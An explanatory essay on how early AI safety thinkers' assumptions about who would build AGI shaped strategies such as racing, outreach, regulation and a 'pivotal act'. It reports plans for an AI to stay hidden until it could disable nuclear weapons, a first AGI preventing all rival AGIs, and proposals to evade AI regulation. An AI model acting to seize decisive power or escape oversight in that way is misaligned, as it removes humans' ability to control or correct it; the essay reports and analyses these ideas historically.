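# How assumptions about who builds AGI shaped early AI safety strategy

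## Who might build AGI, and why safety plans depend on the answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. In the late 1990s, when no such system was close to being built, a few people began to ask how to keep one from doing catastrophic harm. They had to guess who would build it, and some pictured a brilliant programmer while others pictured a government laboratory or a large company. The guess mattered because most safety plans try to change what somebody does, and the methods that work depend on who that is. For example, advice that would persuade a colleague may not change what a corporation does, and a law that constrains corporations may have no effect on a hobbyist.

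### From AGI to superintelligence

People disagree about exactly what counts as AGI. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 safety experts held in 2023 and 2024, asked about AI that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human, but the experts often preferred their own definitions. Superintelligence, a higher bar, means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

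The idea that such machines would rapidly improve themselves goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

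Good did not name a builder, but the estimated costs suggest a rich one. Simulating all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars. Good doubted that anyone would spend more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, a joking unit based on an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Few private individuals could have paid £100 million, and Good thought even that sum might be hard to raise without building the machine first. Good expected large grants to follow once people and computers working closely together had shown what they could do, by about 1980. Good worried that nobody would pay for the machine, and did not mention rival builders when discussing its cost and value.

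Nearly thirty years later, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the event the Singularity and took a darker view of it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between a person and a machine, and biological improvement of the human mind. With so many routes, there was no single builder to name. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030, and thought it might catch even the researchers responsible off guard, while they believed they were only adjusting some parameters.

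Vinge also doubted that bans would work. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected safety rules built into the machine to fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competition would favour the more dangerous versions. This argument assumes only that there are rivals, whether they are superpowers or hobbyists. An early safety writer's distrust of bans is therefore not evidence that the writer expected a lone genius to build AGI.

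Two more terms come from the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A seed AI is a program, at first less able than a human, built to improve its own design repeatedly. Friendly AI is advanced AI with stable goals that are good for humanity. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated a single seed AI improving itself into a superintelligence as the default case, and advised designers to prepare for this to take weeks or hours. A local takeoff is an intelligence explosion of this kind inside one project, which outgrows the rest of the world before others catch up. If takeoff is local, the character of one developer could settle the outcome for everybody, so a wrong guess about who comes first does more damage than it would if progress were spread evenly over many projects.

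### Three assumed developers

An assumed developer is the kind of person or organisation that a safety plan assumes, explicitly or implicitly, will build the first AGI. The three common kinds are a lone genius or small team, a well-funded institution (which may be a government), and a frontier company (one that trains the most capable and expensive AI models of its time). They differ in how many there would be, whether outsiders could see them, what they would need, and what would motivate them.

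In the lone-genius scenario, building AGI takes only an insight and an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence required falling as computing power grows, so that the smartest existing project would succeed first. While hardware is scarce, perhaps nobody is clever enough. With vast amounts of it, "any good hacker" might manage, and with still more, someone might create AI by accident. The scenario therefore covers both a handful of exceptional people, whom other researchers probably know by name, and a crowd of strangers. Outsiders would struggle to notice either at work, because a small team buys nothing unusual and needs nobody's permission. Argument and reputation might influence its members, but money and law have less influence because the team needs neither a grant nor a licence.

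A well-funded institution might be a national laboratory, a military programme or a university consortium. Good's machine, with its multimillion-dollar computer and its grants, fits most easily into this category. Such projects are expensive, so there would be few of them. Whoever pays for a project can see it, but a state can hide a laboratory from other states, as the United States hid the Manhattan Project. The project needs funding for years, so officials, funders and scientific advisers can all influence it, as can fear of a foreign rival. Domestic law has less influence when the government that writes the law also runs the laboratory.

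Frontier companies are also few, and they are harder to hide. They need investors, specialised chips, electricity and customers, all of which leave traces in contracts, planning applications and product launches. But outsiders can know the address of a data centre without knowing what the company is training there. Courts, regulators, investors, customers and employees can all put pressure on a company, as can competitors, who usually push it to move faster.

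Three broad strategies correspond to these views of who might build AGI. One is to win the race, by having a careful group build AGI before a careless one does. Another is outreach to researchers, to persuade the people likely to build AGI to take its dangers seriously. The third is regulation, in which governments set and enforce rules for developers.

| If the builder is | Winning the race | Outreach to researchers | Regulation |
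|---|---|---|---|
| a lone genius or small team | Affordable for a small careful group, which cannot tell how close its rivals are | Can reach people known in the field; misses strangers | Little grip, since inspectors do not know where to look |
| a well-funded institution | Beyond a small group's means unless it joins or advises the project | Works through the project's scientists and the officials who fund it | Needs the government's consent, or a treaty if governments are rivals |
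| a frontier company | Requires a careful group to raise company-sized sums or join a company | Works through founders and staff, against commercial pressure | Strongest grip: few developers, known sites, assets to fine |

A law that forbids building AGI without a licence would be easier to enforce against a company with a visible data centre than against an unknown programmer with a desktop computer. An official can visit the data centre and a court can fine its owner, but inspectors wouldn't know to look for the programmer. Recent laws rely on the same difference when they apply above a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training.

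The number of developers affects outreach too. Yudkowsky considered a future with so much computing power that a project could get ahead by skipping the work on Friendliness. Safety would then depend on every competent project choosing to do that work, and humanity might survive with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". Persuading every developer gets harder as their number grows, even if each one is open to argument.

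### The organisations

Six groups of people appear again and again in this history.

- The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) began in 2000 to work on Friendly AI and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.
- The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom led at the University of Oxford, studied threats to humanity's survival, including superintelligence.
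- GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, gave rise to Open Philanthropy, which became a major funder of AI safety work.
- DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010 and later bought by Google, had among its founders Shane Legg, whom *Big Picture AI Safety* describes as largely motivated by AI safety.
- OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and gave safety as a primary reason for its existence.
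- Anthropic started in 2021, when researchers left OpenAI because they thought it not safety-conscious enough.

The last three are now frontier companies. People who worried about AGI therefore helped create the developers that later safety plans had to deal with, so an account in which strategists only observed and reacted to the builders would be incomplete.

### Telling influence from coincidence

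An assumption and a strategy can appear in the same document without one having shaped the other. The case that the assumption shaped the strategy is good if planners gave it as their reason, if the strategy changed when the assumption did, and if rival explanations, such as a lack of money, political views or the planners' self-image, account for the facts less well.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky rejected both regulation and a ban on AI, but the possibility of a small builder was only one of his stated reasons for opposing a ban and hardly a reason for opposing regulation. He argued that computing power would keep getting cheaper, bringing AI within reach of states that ignored a ban, then smaller factions, and then "a lone hacker in a basement". He objected to regulation because legislators would enforce whichever theory of Friendliness sounded most plausible to them, and because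 nobody could verify in court that a project had truly followed a sound one. Both objections apply fully to a large company that regulators could easily find. He preferred what the work calls selective support, in which SIAI would run its own Friendly AI project and urge other projects to adopt the same ideas.

Elsewhere in the same work, the strategy does change with the assumption about who builds AGI. Yudkowsky considered a future in which cheap computing power had made AI much easier to build than Friendly AI. If clever researchers still made faster progress than everyone else, humanity would be safer, though not safe, because the brightest people were the most likely to handle the problem well. If funding mattered far more than cleverness, safety would depend on how widely the AI community had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. This is one author's reasoning about hypothetical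 cases. An organisation that changed its strategy after changing its mind about who would build AGI would be much stronger evidence that the assumption shaped strategy.

Even a real change in strategy may not reflect a new view about who will build AGI. Jamie Bernardi, one of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, credited OpenAI's release of ChatGPT with the surge of interest in AI among policymakers. Someone who started working on regulation in 2023 may have concluded that companies would build AGI, or may only have noticed that policymakers had become more receptive.

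Two of the experts interviewed offered rival explanations for the movement's long neglect of government. Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments, little faith that people could solve coordination problems, and a dislike of consensus views. Holly Elmore suspected motivated reasoning, in which people wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. Both were judging years afterwards, and nobody from MIRI was available to respond, so their explanations are better treated as hypotheses than as findings. But they can be tested. If planners avoided regulation because they mistrusted government, they should have gone on avoiding it even after they came to expect a company to build AGI. If they simply enjoyed technical work, they should have kept to it after policymakers began to listen. If the obstacle was instead a lack of money, which ruled out both lobbying and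 a data centre, their plans should have changed when donations grew, whatever they believed about who would build AGI.

The three pictures overlapped in time, so dates are of limited help in telling them apart. Good was already thinking of sums in the hundreds of millions in 1965. Yudkowsky's circle had a plan for an open-source AI industry in 1999–2000, and a single chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* deals with rogue states, commercial projects, non-profits and hackers. In 2013 MIRI acknowledged that few people gave a non-profit research organisation much chance of being the first to build AI, yet its new mission statement kept the option of doing so "as necessary". The phrase was a compromise between Yudkowsky, who was more confident that MIRI or a group like it ought to make the attempt, and the colleague who negotiated the wording with him, who hoped that MIRI would never have to.

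## Founding plans: a small team that builds AGI itself

The words "as necessary" in MIRI's 2013 mission statement were what remained of a much bolder plan. In January 2000, Yudkowsky planned to reach smarter-than-human AI within about ten years by starting an industry, but by April 2001 he planned to do it with one private team.

Founding documents like these are a better guide to people's public reasons than to their private motives, because the documents also had to attract donors and staff. In a recruitment notice, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, SIAI told readers that so few people were working to avert human extinction that one newcomer might "tip the balance". Even when a plan's reasons support its conclusion, a reader can't tell whether the people who wrote it would have wanted to build AGI anyway.

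### An open-source industry by 2010

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, started from a finished seed AI and worked backwards to the tools programmers would need to write one. He thought nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, was the most likely cause of human extinction, and that a smarter-than-human AI could prevent the catastrophe if it arrived in time. Building AI quickly was therefore a safety measure in his plan. He set 2010 as the target and would have preferred 2005, though he admitted that 2010 was not the most likely date.

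Yudkowsky believed that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build. He thought a team working alone would use up its resources writing and testing a few simple algorithms, so he wanted to spread the work. Volunteers would develop the core of the AI as open-source software, and companies would find uses for it and pay for further progress. His model was the Web, where small teams designed the basic technology and the rest of the world supplied the content.

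The first product would be AI that helped programmers find bugs and made software cheaper to develop. By his figures, information technology made up half of US capital spending, so a significant saving would be reason enough for companies to adopt the AI. This work was also a step towards self-improvement, because an AI that understands source code is closer to understanding its own. A new programming language, Flare, would come early, partly because volunteers would find it easier to understand than AI and its success would make the harder AI project more credible. He guessed that the AI software would need at least four years to gain a substantial number of users, which left six years for everything else.

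Only then would a research project finish the seed AI. Once the AI showed signs of being able to improve itself all the way, the project would quietly rent the best available supercomputer, perhaps for a few days at a cost of a couple of million dollars. Yudkowsky expected the resulting mind to develop advanced nanotechnology within a couple of weeks, using cheap equipment in the institute's basement. It would stay hidden until it could disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots.

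Even in this version, a small group would take the decisive step, with the industry supporting it. The proposed Singularity Institute would start with one or two full-time developers, grow to a couple of dozen people and pay for the final project. Yudkowsky wanted committed believers at the top so that nobody would back out when the time came to run the last program.

He also expected opposition. The easiest path required, among other things, "no interference from politicians", and supporters were to resist attempts to regulate AI and evade any rules that passed. He suggested keeping copies of the work in several other countries and being prepared to move the project to Australia or China. If a government banned AI research, programmers could send in encrypted code anonymously. He had already dropped the idea of running the final program across the Internet, largely because he expected such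 a public target to attract protest and legislation.

Yudkowsky's hostility to regulation did not depend on the assumption that a small team would build AGI. He also wanted no rules for an open-source industry with corporate customers, which is about as visible as a developer can be. His signature on the email announcing the plan on 1 January 2000 included the words "Voting for Libertarians". A signature is weak evidence of a political philosophy, but a general distrust of government would explain his view of regulation, whoever he expected to build AGI.

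### The change to a private team

Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded SIAI in July 2000. Yudkowsky soon added a note at the top of the plan to explain that much of it was obsolete. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that SIAI did not currently plan to use open-source development, and that the long sequence of technologies had shrunk to three stages of a seed AI "designed by a private research team". He attributed the changes largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. The original strategies remained a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

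This is the clearest case in the early record of a changed assumption changing a strategy. One person wrote both plans within about sixteen months, explained why they differed, and named the discovery that would make him return to the first. A private team could build a seed AI if it needed few resources; otherwise, the work would take an industry.

Even so, the case has weaknesses. Yudkowsky changed his estimate of the resources needed to build AGI, and his new view of who would build it followed from that. The estimate rested on his own theory of how to design a mind, which had not been tested in a working system. SIAI's founding may also have contributed, since an institute with donors can hire a team far more easily than it can start an industry, and he called the new understanding the main cause, not the only one. The earlier plan already had a small group taking the last step, so the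 revision mostly removed the years of industry-building before it.

He opposed regulation when he expected an industry to do most of the work, and he still opposed it in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), when he expected a private team to do it. His assumptions about who would build AGI therefore explain much of his move away from open source but very little of his opposition to regulation.

### How a careful team could win

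A team that takes extra care risks being beaten to AGI by one that does not. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky responded to this worry by estimating that making an AI Friendly should take no more than a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the work. A careless rival could save that time, but he thought the saving would probably matter less than ordinary differences in funding and talent. His estimate did not cover a future in which computing power was so abundant that developers could evolve an AI by trial and error instead of designing it. In that case, teaching the AI to be Friendly might take up most of their effort.

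Because Yudkowsky trusted the cleverest researchers, he also argued against expert review. He reasoned that a review board could help only if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board, and that the board would meanwhile be imposing its ideas on all the better ones. This argument depends on the assumption that projects lead because of their insight, so that the leader has already shown some of the ability that safety requires. Being in front is no evidence of good judgement if the race goes to whoever has the most money.

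SIAI's policy of selective support also suited an organisation without influence. Yudkowsky pointed out that a campaign for regulation achieves nothing until it has enough political power to pass a law, whereas each new supporter of Friendly AI helps immediately. This is a good reason for any small group to choose selective support, no matter who will build AGI, so SIAI's lack of power may explain its choice just as well as its theory does.

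In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wanted both safety and speed. He thought it best to create Friendly AI soon after computers became powerful enough, since waiting would not make Friendliness any easier. He also thought that designers who slowed their AI's self-improvement to check on it should do so only briefly, because a less careful project might overtake them.

SIAI's turn from speeding AI up to making it safe was gradual, so any single date for it, whether 2003 or 2005, is somewhat arbitrary. LittleSis, a website that profiles organisations, describes SIAI as founded to accelerate AI and focused on its risks since 2005. But Yudkowsky had already written at length about the danger in 2001. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he revised his account of what a Friendly AI should try to do. An old page on SIAI's website still gave its mission as hastening the Singularity after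 SIAI no longer held that view.

The plan for a small team outlasted its original justification. In 2000, the team was meant to work quickly so that AI could save people from nanotechnology. A few years later, the concern was that somebody else's AI might kill them, and the team now had to be careful. Supporters may have had other reasons for liking the plan, such as wanting to do the work themselves. The new justification may also have been a good one.

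### Everyone, most people, or one group

Yudkowsky (2006) set out the new justification in a draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". The chapter appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, and fails if one person or small group refuses. Getting the whole world to give up a technology is usually of this kind.
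- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large group, such as a legislature or the countries of the United Nations. Slowing a dangerous technology down is an example.
- A local strategy needs one group with enough talent, will and money to complete a particular task, such as speeding up a technology that it favours.

He considered unanimous strategies unworkable. Majoritarian ones sometimes succeed, but they take decades, enormous effort and some luck. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is difficult, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

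Which kind could work for AI depended on how much harm one hostile AI could do and how well Friendly AIs could protect people from it. Yudkowsky regarded both as facts about the technology that people could not choose. He described four combinations of the two.

| One hostile AI can | Friendly AI can | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| do damage, but not cause a global catastrophe | outweigh a hostile minority, if most AIs are Friendly | Most developers succeed, perhaps with the help of laws (majoritarian) |
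| do damage, but not cause a global catastrophe | hold off any number of hostile AIs, with the help of human institutions | Somebody succeeds (easy local) |
| destroy humanity, if it is first past some threshold of intelligence | stop hostile AIs, if it is first past the threshold | The first developer succeeds, at the first attempt (difficult local) |
| destroy humanity, whatever the Friendly AIs do | not stop people from building more AIs | Every developer succeeds, every time (unanimous) |

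Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in machine intelligence were likely, a theory called local takeoff, so he planned for that difficult case. Someone would then have to build a Friendly AI before anyone else built AI to a lower standard, and SIAI offered to do it.

Expecting a small team to build AGI favours a local strategy, in which one careful group builds it, for two reasons. A ban would need every group to comply, so a single missed group could defeat it, and a charity could afford to fund the careful project. If the first AGI costs ten billion dollars instead, a ban has to cover only a few groups, and the careful group has to raise that much money.

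A local strategy does not require a small team, because a government laboratory could also be the one group that builds AGI first. SIAI could hope to be that group only if AGI was also cheap to build.

Yudkowsky was now less hostile to law than he had been in 2001. He thought that if no single AI could cause a catastrophe, it might be enough for legislators to make researchers report how they planned to keep their AIs Friendly, or to penalise those whose AIs caused damage. He planned for sharp jumps in AI capability because strategies designed for slow progress would fail catastrophically if a jump came, while technical work on Friendly AI would be useful either way. His view of regulation now depended on a stated assumption about how quickly AI would improve, not about how large its builder would be.

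### Hibbard's case for law and openness

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard (2003), of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, studied SIAI's guidelines and *Creating Friendly AI* and concluded that the institute had ignored politics. He agreed that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas and that many of them would want AI to serve everyone, but he doubted that they would stay in control. They would publish their ideas, sell them or develop them for an employer, or a government might seize them, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", rather than on the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks.

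Hibbard thus distinguished the person who has the idea from the owner of the machine, whereas the lone-genius scenario treats them as the same person. He argued that the owner would decide what the AI valued, which would be profit for a corporation and political and military power for a government. The programmers' good intentions would matter little. He wanted a public movement strong enough to make governments regulate AI, with an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. He compared this regulation to existing controls on cars, household chemicals and pollution.

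Hibbard and Yudkowsky can be compared unusually closely because they were discussing the same documents on the same mailing list. They expected different organisations to end up in control, and each preferred the strategy that fitted his own expectation. They also disagreed about politics. Hibbard accused SIAI of contempt for the democratic process, though it did ask him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, suggested that a key difference was how quickly they expected the Singularity to develop. Because these three disagreements were mixed together, it is impossible to tell from the exchange which mattered most.

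Hibbard's second proposal was to publish the design of any advanced AI. His paper *Open Source AI*, from 2007 or later, argued that the people who design and pay for superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not. The usual safeguard against corrupt agents is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. Publication would also let outsiders search for errors, including any in a supposed proof that an AI would stay friendly. Hibbard found SIAI's position puzzling. He asked who but a government could enforce strict constraints on AI, if they were needed, and whether SIAI meant to create an AI that took control of the world before governments could react and before much better-funded competitors could build their own.

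Malicious people could also use a published design. Hibbard replied that well-meaning developers would have to outcompete them, and that democratic governments, with more technological resources than any other institution, would win the race if they had time to respond. He thought they would, because even an AI of human ability might need years or decades of learning before an intelligence explosion. If the explosion took only weeks, his reply would fail. He admitted that his evidence for the benefits of openness was slight. It came from running open-source graphics projects since 1989, and people can do little harm by misusing graphics software.

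Yudkowsky had wanted open-source AI in 2000 for the free labour and ideas, while hoping to keep politicians away. Hibbard wanted it in order to involve the public. So a plan to publish everything doesn't reliably show who its author expects to build AGI. SIAI did not always keep its development closed, either. Goertzel became its director of research in early 2007, and under him it sponsored an open-source AI project, though Yudkowsky, its founder, had set that approach aside more than six years earlier.

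### Half a million dollars a year

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell interviewed SIAI's staff and published his notes. They told him their ultimate mission was to make sure someone built Friendly AI before anyone built the unfriendly kind. SIAI was spending about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and several researchers received room, board and $1,500 a month.

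Building Friendly AI was still the long-term aim, and Yudkowsky was going to an AGI conference partly to make contacts for a future team. The staff said the project could cost several million dollars a year once the right people and groundwork were in place. So they still thought AGI might be cheap enough for a successful charity to fund. Hibbard's computer, by contrast, would have cost ten thousand times what SIAI spent in a year.

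Karnofsky accepted that unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's survival, but doubted that SIAI had the right team or approach. He suggested that it prove its ability by selling harmless products, such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff hesitated because publishing knowledge useful for building any kind of AGI could help the wrong people. This caution makes the most sense if rivals lack ideas, but a company with a very large computer could also use a published idea, so SIAI's secrecy does not prove that it was thinking only of small teams. The staff also blamed their thin record on changes of direction. Yudkowsky had dropped Flare, an early step in the 2000 plan, because he decided it was the wrong problem to solve.

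SIAI had described its limits more openly the year before. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was mainly a software problem awaiting new insight, which would give a small team its best chance. But they called SIAI "too small to carry out all the needed research" and hoped to start research programmes that others would continue. They also thought a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because AI offered large benefits and competitive advantages. These tempt rich countries and large companies at least as much as hackers, so this objection to a treaty doesn't assume that small groups would build AI.

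The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), which came out six months after Karnofsky's interview, does not list building an AGI among its tasks. The institute intended to solve open problems in the theory of Friendly AI, recruit people, raise money and run itself better. Staff would look for researchers at universities and mathematics competitions, and arrange lines of credit because paying salaries and renting event spaces sometimes left the institute short of cash. The institute did not expect to start building an AGI even with an extra $500,000 a year, which would have roughly doubled its income. It would spend that money on two more full-time researchers, a two-week summer programme and some prizes.

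The interview suggests that SIAI had postponed the project, since its staff had spoken of a future team only months earlier. They may also have left it out of the published plan because outsiders such as Karnofsky found it hard to believe, but the plan doesn't show whether this was a reason.

MIRI's 2013 mission statement kept the same order of priorities, listing research first, then raising awareness, then advising researchers, leaders and the public, and only then building an AI. The colleague who had agreed on the wording with Yudkowsky worried that the world's elites might ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, too late to develop the mathematics of Friendly AI. That is a reason to start research early whether a charity, a company or a government builds AGI first.

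### The pivotal act

By 2017 MIRI's plan was for a careful project, not necessarily MIRI itself, to build an early AGI and use it to perform a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. The AGI needed to be only capable enough for that act, because MIRI thought a more limited system would be easier to make safe.

The idea of using the first AI to remove the danger was old. In 2000 Yudkowsky had imagined it disabling nuclear weapons. In *Creating Friendly AI* he went further, expecting a Friendly superintelligence to become something like an operating system for the whole Solar System, able to step in if anyone tried to create a mind in order to abuse it. He argued that if each new superintelligence governed its own territory, one would eventually attack the others. The difficult local case in his 2006 chapter also required the first Friendly AI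 to be able to stop hostile ones.

The pivotal act plan left less to the machine than Yudkowsky's earlier plan. In 2001 he held that a Friendly AI, not its programmers, would decide whether the operating-system arrangement was a good idea. He also saw no good reason for it to advance towards superintelligence at less than full speed. For a pivotal act, people choose the task and keep the system as limited as the task allows. The danger had also changed, from nanotechnology in 2000 to AGI built by other people. By 2017 DeepMind and OpenAI were working with far more money than MIRI had, so MIRI could hardly count on building AGI first.

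Throughout, the strategy was for one group to act without waiting for a legislature or a treaty, and everyone else would live with the result. Hibbard had observed that AI, much more than nuclear or biological weapons, can prevent other people from developing the same technology. He took this as a reason not to let an elite keep AI secret. Supporters of a pivotal act start from the same observation but want the right group to build AGI first.

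If local takeoff is correct, one group will settle the outcome whether it is a charity or a company, and that may be why the strategy outlived the belief that SIAI could do the work alone. Alternatively, the planners may have liked the idea of acting alone and found new reasons for it as the old ones failed. One later change counts against this second explanation: MIRI eventually turned to campaigning for a halt, in which governments would control AI chips to prevent superintelligence, as the website If Anyone Builds It describes in *Can a technology really be stopped?*

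## The theoretical case for and against a small team

SIAI's plans relied on one project getting so far ahead of the rest of the world that nobody could stop it or catch up. The argument that a few people could run such a project has four steps:

1. Intelligence rests on a few deep insights, which a handful of clever people could find.
2. Computers are already fast enough to run a program based on those insights, or soon will be, so the team does not need a fortune.
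3. The program can improve itself, because designing AI is one of the things an intelligent program can do.
4. Each improvement helps with the next, so the first project to get this far may outgrow everyone else.

The claims about insights and computers explain how a small team could build AGI, and the claims about self-improvement explain why coming first would matter so much. Either set of claims could be true without the other. A company might spend ten billion dollars on an AI that then improves itself until it surpasses the rest of the world, or a few programmers might build an AGI that improves slowly and has to compete with a dozen others.

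The case for a small team depends most on the claim that intelligence requires only a few insights. If it requires thousands of small discoveries, a small team is unlikely to make them all, and its program will need thousands more to improve itself. Cheap computers would do little to solve either problem.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, challenged this argument in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was slang for a local takeoff. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky defining it as a local increase in ability, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", that leaves one AI far smarter than anything else around.

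Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and both wanted somebody to work on making it friendly. Hanson even expected very fast growth. He counted four earlier jumps in the growth rate, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and estimated from them that after the next jump the economy would take between a week and a month to double. But he doubted that one project would capture the gains. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

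Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses each of its tools to improve the others. It keeps the best versions to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and videoconferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have saved it, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

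He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leads are larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when each win provides resources for the next. They are smaller when firms share standards and can copy each other's work, and when firms buy from one another, since some of the winner's gains then go to its suppliers. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage over everyone else. He attributed the difference mainly to information becoming much harder to keep from competitors.

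Yudkowsky accepted all of Hanson's conditions and added some of his own. Of these, he cared most about how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools may have made his engineers more productive, but they could not give them better brains, whereas an AI could redesign its own mind.

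Yudkowsky's main examples came from biology. For billions of years nothing in the universe copied itself, then a molecule did, and its descendants covered the Earth. Nobody could have predicted this by extending earlier trends. Human brains also routinely find solutions faster than evolution does in whole species with a million times their mass. He therefore distrusted forecasts based on past growth rates. Human engineers thinking at human speed had produced the steady improvement in computer chips, and he saw no reason for that trend to hold once the engineers were machines thinking a million times faster.

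Hanson and Yudkowsky both argued from very few cases. Hanson had four jumps in growth, and he gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the next would not follow the pattern. Yudkowsky had two takeovers, by the first life and by humans, and in neither could the losers learn from the winner. Chimpanzees, for example, could not copy human language. Rival AI companies can read each other's papers and recruit each other's staff, which makes their situation more like Hanson's examples, at least until one company's AI is doing most of the research in secret.

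The theories for and against a small team led to different strategies. If one project will outgrow the rest of the world, the priority is to make sure that project is careful. Hanson advised anyone who feared a single dominant winner to encourage whatever keeps competitors close together, including shared standards, antitrust enforcement, and deals in which firms own large stakes in each other. These are ordinary uses of law, property and markets, and they require many developers who trade with one another. The two strategies also conflict, because sharing a design keeps competitors level if nobody can get far ahead, but helps the least careful of them if somebody can.

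The exchange is better evidence that each man's beliefs fit together than that his theory produced the others. Hanson was an economist who recommended economists' remedies, and Yudkowsky had co-founded an institute to build AI eight years before the debate.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the dispute precise enough to be tested against evidence. He asked what returns an AI would get on cognitive reinvestment, which means using its intelligence to obtain better algorithms or more and faster computers, then using the added intelligence to do the same again.

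Suppose two projects each begin with an improvement worth 10 points of ability. Each improvement makes possible another that is 1.2 times as large in the first project and 0.8 times as large in the second.

| Improvements made | Total gain, each 1.2 times the last | Total gain, each 0.8 times the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 260 | 45 |
| 20 | 1,867 | 49 |
| 30 | 11,819 | 50 |

The project with the lower return never stops improving, but its total gain can never exceed 50 points. The other project's gain has no limit as long as its return stays above 1. A small change in the return, from just below 1 to just above it, therefore determines whether an AI's progress levels off or takes off.

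Yudkowsky explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because a few of the neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same multiplication, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI's growth would similarly depend on how long each round of improvement takes and how much it yields. Rewriting software or renting more servers takes much less time than building a chip factory.

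He sketched three possibilities:

- In an intelligence fizzle, the return is below 1. Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, so even millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one of them.
- In an intelligence combustion, the return is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. No single AI matters much beside billions of people, so growth speeds up gradually and everywhere. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
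- In an intelligence explosion, the return is well above 1 and the rounds are short. The first AI to reach this point improves its own software, acquires far more hardware and outgrows everybody.

His evidence for the explosion was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence had not become drastically harder to improve as it grew. He admitted that this was very simplified. The argument is also based on natural selection, and engineers may run out of easy improvements at a different rate.

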